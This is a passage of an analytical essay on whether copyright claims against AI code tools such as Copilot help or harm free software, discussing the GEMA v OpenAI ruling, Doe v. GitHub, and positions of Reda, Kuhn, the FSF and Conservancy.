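The court held that the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers were infringing reproductions, and that OpenAI also infringed by making them available to the public. It held OpenAI responsible rather than the users, because the company had chosen the training data and the users had only asked simple questions. The ruling is strong evidence against the broad version of Reda's argument, because the court found infringement even though a machine had produced the answers. It is consistent with the point about snippets, since nine song lyrics are not comparable to a snippet like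 "i = i+1".

The judges also held that the models themselves contained copies, even though a model stores numbers rather than readable text, because the lyrics could be extracted from it. They refused to apply the text and data mining exception to those copies. The judgment was not final when the court issued it, and OpenAI said that it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under British law because it did not store the photographs it had learned from. The cases differ in their facts as well as their law, as GEMA could show that the model in its case reproduced whole texts. If higher courts follow the Munich court, a code model would infringe by having memorised distinctive functions, even before anyone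 prompts it for them.

The law firm Clifford Chance (2022) quotes terms under which Copilot's users retain "responsibility" for the suggestions they include in their code. The FSFE warns that whoever distributes infringing code is usually liable, even if they didn't know a model had copied it. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the AI company could be liable too, but that would not necessarily protect a programmer who published the code.

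### Is the whole model a derivative work?

Some of Copilot's critics wanted the GPL to cover the entire model. Kuhn wrote that a trained model is "probably" a work based on the GPL programs it learned from, but that nobody could settle the question without examining the model. DeVault was more certain, arguing that the model derives from those programs because it is produced by applying an algorithm to them, and that their licence conditions therefore also apply to its output. DeVault also thought that Copilot's users were entitled to a copy of the model under the GPL.

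This reasoning would wrongly make a novel's word count a derivative work, because counting words also means applying an algorithm to the novel. To be a derivative work, a model must contain some of the protected expression. It may do so where it has memorised passages, but not in what it has learned about programming in general. The Munich ruling concerned nine song lyrics in the models and did not make every sentence that ChatGPT writes a derivative of those lyrics.

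DeVault's claim to a copy of the model faces another obstacle, because the GPL requires only people who pass on copies of a program to share its source code. Under version 3, merely letting users interact with a program over a network doesn't count as passing on a copy. Copilot's users receive suggestions, while the model stays on the company's servers.

Free-software developers have become more cautious on this question. In *Is it free software?*, rfontana (2026) quotes a new licence note for Remind, a calendar program under the GPL. The note says it is "not yet settled" whether a model trained on Remind would be a derivative work. It claims the GPL's protection only if the model is a derivative work and no exception, such as fair use, applies.

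### Doe v. GitHub

The American lawsuit over Copilot did not address whether its output infringes copyright. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) noted during the appeal that the developers who sued never alleged this. They relied on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which in certain cases forbids removing copyright management information (CMI) from a work. CMI includes the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms.

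That choice had practical advantages. Owners of an American work generally have to register it before suing for infringement, and few free-software authors register their work. Fair use is also a defence to infringement. Section 1202 requires no registration and allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation.

On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, ruled against the developers. It held that they had standing, meaning enough of a personal stake to sue, because the complaint's examples of Copilot reproducing the named developers' code "essentially verbatim" plausibly showed a substantial risk of injury. But Miller (2026), writing for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, explained that the claim failed because, by the developers' own account, Copilot created new works that had never contained copyright management information, rather than removing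 it from an existing copy.

The argument depends on the words "remove or alter". Someone who downloads a program and deletes the author's name has removed it, but someone who writes a new program and leaves the name out, Miller wrote, "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything". According to Vaughan-Nichols's *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (2026), the judges did not want to turn "run-of-the-mill copyright-infringement claims into DMCA claims". Similarity may still help a future plaintiff. *Doe v. Github* (2026), by CCIA, a technology industry group that supported GitHub in the case, acknowledges that similarity can be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed CMI from a copy.

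The court used the phrase "new works" to distinguish generated code from an altered copy. It did not consider whether Copilot's code qualifies for copyright, and calling the code "new" does not mean it is lawful. The judges recognised that generating code may itself infringe, as Karen Sandler, a lawyer who heads the Software Freedom Conservancy, told Vaughan-Nichols. However, they had no infringement claim to decide.

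The developers also tried an "input" theory, that the companies had stripped CMI while preparing the training data. The court declined to consider it because they had not properly raised it, writing that the complaint "is not about training." Another plaintiff could raise this theory. Kuhn reports that GitHub claimed to have removed the GPL's text from the training set, which might be useful evidence. The plaintiff would also have to show that the companies knew or had reason to know that removing it would help or hide infringement.

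Two breach-of-contract claims remain before the district court. They could matter to Reda's argument because a contract can forbid what copyright allows. The developers would still have to show that the companies agreed to the licences and overcome the objection that federal copyright law displaces contract claims that merely repeat its protections.

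## Would stronger copyright help or harm free software?

Stronger copyright would probably do free software more harm than good. Free-software developers often need to copy or reverse-engineer other people's code, and large rightsholders would gain new grounds for stopping them. But most of Copilot's critics deny that they want stronger copyright. They say that GitHub broke existing rules, and that if free-software developers stopped insisting on those rules, copyleft would lose its main means of enforcement while Microsoft kept its own copyrights.

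### Reda's three warnings

Reda sees copyleft as a response to strong copyright, and expects that any new power to forbid copying would mainly serve owners who want to restrict it. Free-software developers would gain another way to enforce the GPL, but record labels, publishers and Microsoft could use the same power to limit sharing.

Reda first warns about the EU press publishers' right, which publishers lobbied for and won. It covers online uses of their articles and, unlike copyright, does not require originality. Reda says publishers wanted to stop search engines from showing single sentences, and that programmers who demand control over the smallest snippets of code are endorsing the same idea. That criticism is fair to anyone who claims to own "i = i+1", but the commenters who answered Reda mostly complained about whole functions, such as the one from *Quake III*. The right also turned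 out narrower than Reda's description suggests, because the 2019 directive exempts "individual words or very short extracts". Still, Like Company is already asserting it against Google in a dispute over AI.

Reda's second warning is that if machine output counted as a work, a record label could train an AI on its catalogue, generate every imaginable tune and forbid everyone else to use them. This would require a law that gives machine output its own copyright. Copilot's critics don't need such a law, because a programmer whose function Copilot repeats can rely on the copyright in the original function. Even under such a law, a songwriter who had never heard the label's tunes could write an identical one without infringing, though proving that in court might be expensive.

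Finally, Reda warns that companies were already lobbying for rights in machine-made works at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. But the WIPO sentence Reda quotes shows only that the agency was asking whether the law should change. American officials and judges have since refused to protect output with no human author, so what Reda feared has not happened in the US, where Microsoft is based.

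### Extending the law or enforcing it?

Reda's accusation assumes that applying the GPL to Copilot would extend copyright. One commenter replied, "Nobody wants to make copyright stronger", and added that the problem was large companies ignoring existing copyright. DeVault accepts that a person who studies free programs and applies what they learn to original projects does not create derivative works. But DeVault regards machine learning as "a glorified pattern recognition and reproduction engine" rather than a form of study, which would mean the GPL already covers what Copilot does.

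In a reply under Reda's essay, eevee objects to GitHub's exploitation of the code for proprietary companies, but not on copyright grounds. Eevee would "honestly prefer if ML were considered fair use", though with some difficult lines to draw. Eevee could therefore accept Reda's argument about copyright and still object to what GitHub is doing.

Only some objections to Copilot would extend copyright. A programmer who objects when Copilot repeats a long, distinctive function is enforcing existing law. One who claims a share in everything Copilot writes is asking to extend it, because copyright has never covered techniques. Objections to training are harder to classify in the US, where no court had ruled on the question as of 2021.

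Part of Reda's warning applies even when the critics are only enforcing the law. If a court reads copyright broadly to help a GPL developer, other copyright holders, such as record labels, can cite the decision in their own lawsuits.

### Kuhn's case for claiming everything

Kuhn's 2022 essay is the fullest answer to this question, although it does not mention Reda. Kuhn shares much of Reda's outlook, and writes that draconian copyright law "generally horrifies software freedom activists". He thinks nearly all of them would prefer new rules written in the public interest. He isn't against AI-written code either, and imagines a shared archive of models that anyone may copy and retrain, as long as they release the new models, the training data and the resulting code under copyleft. He judges any practice by whether it increases or decreases users' rights to copy, share, modify and reinstall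 their software.

His disagreement with Reda is about tactics. He says copyleft exists because rewriting copyright law was politically hopeless, and lobbying has only become more expensive since. He expects software and media companies to keep controlling copyright legislation indefinitely, so activists have to work with the law they have. Copyleft does this by using the opponent's strength against them, which is why activists call it a "judo move".

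Kuhn argues that if activists claim less than the law might give them, companies exploit the concession and still claim as much as they can for their own works. He adds that giving up copyright would not free users, because companies also restrict software through contracts and patents. He concludes that activists must take a "copyleft maximalist approach", reading copyleft to cover everything copyright covers, until courts or legislatures remove all legal means of controlling what people do with software.

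Kuhn suspected GitHub of such a double standard. In June 2021 the Software Freedom Conservancy asked GitHub and Microsoft why, if Copilot raised no licensing concerns, Microsoft hadn't also trained it on its own large proprietary programs, such as Office. The companies had no immediate answer and promised to get back to the Conservancy, but they still hadn't done so when Kuhn published his essay in February 2022.

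A commenter on LWN later answered the same question by saying that Copilot was trained on public GitHub code, which included plenty of Microsoft's. Office's source code is secret, and Microsoft could want to keep it out of a model because a suggestion might show part of it to a competitor, whether or not Microsoft believes that training infringes copyright. But that explanation is awkward for GitHub too, since it assumes that Copilot can repeat its training data.

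Kuhn is right that Microsoft would not have given up any of its rights in Office because free-software developers limited their own claims. He says less about what would happen if copyright maximalists won and every other copyright owner could use the same precedent. Since he does not expect legislators to weaken anyone's copyright, his temporary policy could become permanent.

Kuhn's maximalism applies to existing licences. In *Brief update about software freedom and artificial intelligence*, posted to a mailing list for Debian, a volunteer-built free operating system, Kuhn (2023) advised "extreme caution" about writing new copyleft terms against machine learning. He recalled that activists had rushed to add patent clauses to version 3 of the GPL. He thought the clauses achieved basically nothing that version 2 had not, and gave corporate lawyers alarming text to campaign against. He wanted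 activists first to raise public awareness and enforce the terms they already had.

### Copyleft and trade secrets

A commenter on Reda's essay thought it had left out half of what copyleft does. "It attacks trade secrets, using copyrights as leverage", the commenter wrote. A company that ships a GPL program hands over the source code because it would otherwise have no permission to ship the program. The commenter expected that without copyright on software, many more companies would keep their source code secret and show it only to people who signed confidentiality agreements.

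Reda granted that free-software licences could still use contracts to require publication. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, and without copyright a company could take code from a public website without agreeing to anything. So copyleft would lose more under weak copyright than Reda acknowledges.

This is a good reason to keep copyright in software but a weaker reason to strengthen it. The commenter's example is online services such as Facebook and Google, whose users never see the code. The GPL's sharing requirements don't apply to that code because the companies don't distribute copies of it, and the commenter partly blames early licences that did not use copyright forcefully enough. The Affero GPL, a variant for network services, closes much of this gap with a licence term, without a change in the law. But Kuhn, who helped write it, says it helped users far less than its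 drafters had hoped.

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), the American charity that publishes the GPL, called for papers on Copilot in July 2021 and later published Kuhn's essay as one of them. Another, *Copilot Copying Commons Community Culture*, compares programmers to Indigenous peoples who have seen companies commercialise their botany and art. It concedes that the differences "are not small" but treats the resemblance as "a warning to copyright minimalists" that people who share freely can end up buying their own knowledge back.

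The comparison does more to explain why programmers felt robbed than how copyright would help them. According to the paper, Copilot's suggestions can only occasionally be traced to particular authors and usually draw on the collective efforts of GitHub's contributors. Copyright protects what individual authors have written, so it is poorly suited to protecting a community's shared know-how.

### Who relies more on fair use?

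Several free-software developers shared Reda's worry. Matthew Garrett asked in a July 2021 blog post whether free software would benefit if models were derivative works of their training data. In the Debian discussion, Russ Allbery (2023) feared that people who were rightly disturbed by large AI models were responding by defining fair use narrowly. He thought this was counterproductive, because free software relies on fair use much more than very rich software companies do. Developers need it, for example, to take a proprietary program apart and write a compatible free replacement.

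But Allbery was not sure what the right outcome for AI was, and doubted that anyone else knew. He worried that large models would concentrate power in a few wealthy organisations, which a broad reading of fair use would do nothing to prevent.

A rule requiring permission for training might concentrate power even more. The LWN commenter who answered the question about Microsoft's code argued that such a rule would make it practically impossible to assemble lawful training data without a huge stock of private code. In an earlier LWN debate (2022), another commenter pointed out that free models would face the same obstacle. Many free-software licences are incompatible with one another, so developers might have to train a separate model for each group of licences, at great expense. Unlike Microsoft, a free project could publish its model under the GPL without losing a business, but it would still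 have to check the licences on gigabytes of code.

Debian has had to consider how the broad claim would affect its own software. In a 2025 proposal discussed on LWN, a Debian developer suggested treating AI output as a derivative work of both the training data and the prompt. Code written with a model's help could then be at most as free as the model, so Debian could not have accepted a free program into its main collection if a programmer had used Copilot to write part of it. The rule would exclude free software and have little effect on Microsoft.

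### Who backed whom in *Doe v. GitHub*

In the Copilot appeal, the developers argued that the ban on removing copyright management information applied even when Copilot's output was not identical to their code. The appeal gave outside groups a chance to show who expected to gain from this broad claim, which the Ninth Circuit rejected.

News/Media Alliance, which represents American news publishers, joined the Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers and STM, the association of academic publishers, in filing a brief that supported the developers. STM was particularly concerned about texts that infringers alter slightly or copy only in part. Academic publishers had also fought text mining in Europe, and press publishers had won the right that Reda's first warning was about. As Reda had predicted, the industries he named joined the programmers when they made a broad claim against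 Copilot.

GitHub's supporters included two technology industry groups, Chamber of Progress and CCIA (2025), which fits Kuhn's view that the companies would look after themselves. But a group of law professors and Authors Alliance (2025), an organisation of authors who want their work to circulate widely, also supported GitHub. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*, which lists the briefs, includes another from an app developers' association that supported neither side. Miller's opinion names no free-software organisation among the outside groups.

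EFF and Public Knowledge's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) is the brief closest to Reda's argument. The two groups warn against creating a new right of attribution, using an example relevant to free software. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that Accolade had made fair use of Sega's code by taking it apart to make compatible game cartridges. That work necessarily stripped out copyright notices, so on the Copilot plaintiffs' theory Sega could have brought a second claim. EFF and Public Knowledge concede that most people who make fair use of a work would eventually win such a case, but fear that the threat of a lawsuit and high, unpredictable damages would make many settle first.

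Writing for EFF on the day of the ruling, Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called it a big win for "internet users and programmers", though the developers who lost were programmers too. Both sides said they were defending the law as written. EFF accused the developers of inventing a right, while News/Media Alliance accused GitHub of adding words that Congress had left out.

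### Free-software groups in 2026

The Software Freedom Conservancy has become more practical about AI. Kuhn's essay had advised anyone who wanted to avoid infringing copyright not to use Copilot. By November 2025, the Conservancy's advisers had come to see bans alone as a poor strategy, according to its *Facing LLM-gen-AI in FOSS* (2026). In June 2026 it published *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, which accepts proprietary AI tools as a "strategic compromise" where they greatly speed up work on free software. The Conservancy also asks projects to support people who refuse the tools. It calls the question of licensing and training "undecided" and warns developers against concluding too soon that AI ruins copyleft.

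The Conservancy also advises developers to "Copyleft Everything", including code they generate with AI. That may not work for code without a human author, because without copyright nobody can enforce the licence. Reda called the public-domain status of such code "good news for the open movement". It lets anyone reuse the code, but it also lets a company use the machine-written parts of a GPL program in proprietary software. FSFE describes copyright as a "foundational pillar" of free software's legal framework, but copyright covers less of that software as machines write more of the code.

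The FSF still wants to use copyright as leverage. In March 2026 it announced that Anthropic's training data apparently included *Free as in Freedom*, a book about FSF founder Richard Stallman in which it holds a copyright. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* quotes its demand that AI companies give users the complete model, training data and source code. The headline overstates the threat, because the FSF said only that it would ask for "user freedom as compensation" if it joined a copyright lawsuit and a court found infringement. Its claim might be weak, because the book's licence already allows anyone to copy it.

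The FSF also complains that the law treats people unequally. In *Aaron Swartz's legacy lives on, but who profits from it?*, O'Brien (2026) contrasts the treatment of AI companies with that of the activist Aaron Swartz, whom American prosecutors charged with computer fraud for downloading millions of academic articles. The contrast supports Kuhn's complaint about double standards, but Swartz wanted fewer restrictions on knowledge, as Reda does.

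*Histomat of F/OSS* (2026) agrees that developers would probably lose a legal fight over training, because free-software licences allow use for any purpose. But it calls the law inadequate and argues that the community should reclaim language models rather than reject them.

Some maintainers have added statements about AI to their projects. The maintainer of Remind, who posts on LWN as dskoll, wanted to stop people from training models on the program unless the output was also under the GPL, but only as far as copyright law permits. dskoll was concerned about "copyleft washing", in which somebody passes GPL code through a model and treats very similar output as free of the licence. An earlier version made claims about a model's output, but after comments from other readers, dskoll replaced it with the more careful note about the model itself. Another commenter on LWN (2026) objected that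 any ban on training conflicts with the freedom to study a program, which is part of the definition of free software.

Codeberg, a non-profit alternative to GitHub, relies on its own rules instead of copyright. Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026) report in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* that Codeberg's members voted in July never to train generative AI on users' code. They also voted 358 to 144 to ban "vibe-coded" projects, which are written largely by AI. A host can set such rules without any change in copyright, but it can't stop outsiders from copying the public code it hosts.

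Asahi Linux, which lets people run Linux on Apple's recent Macs, has chosen more copyleft. For years it published most of its own code under the permissive MIT licence so that anyone could reuse it, including the BSDs, free operating systems that mostly use permissive licences too. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that the project is moving everything to the GPL after finding that somebody had used AI to launder a licence. The change may deter some companies, but the BSDs must now accept the GPL's conditions if they want Asahi's new code.
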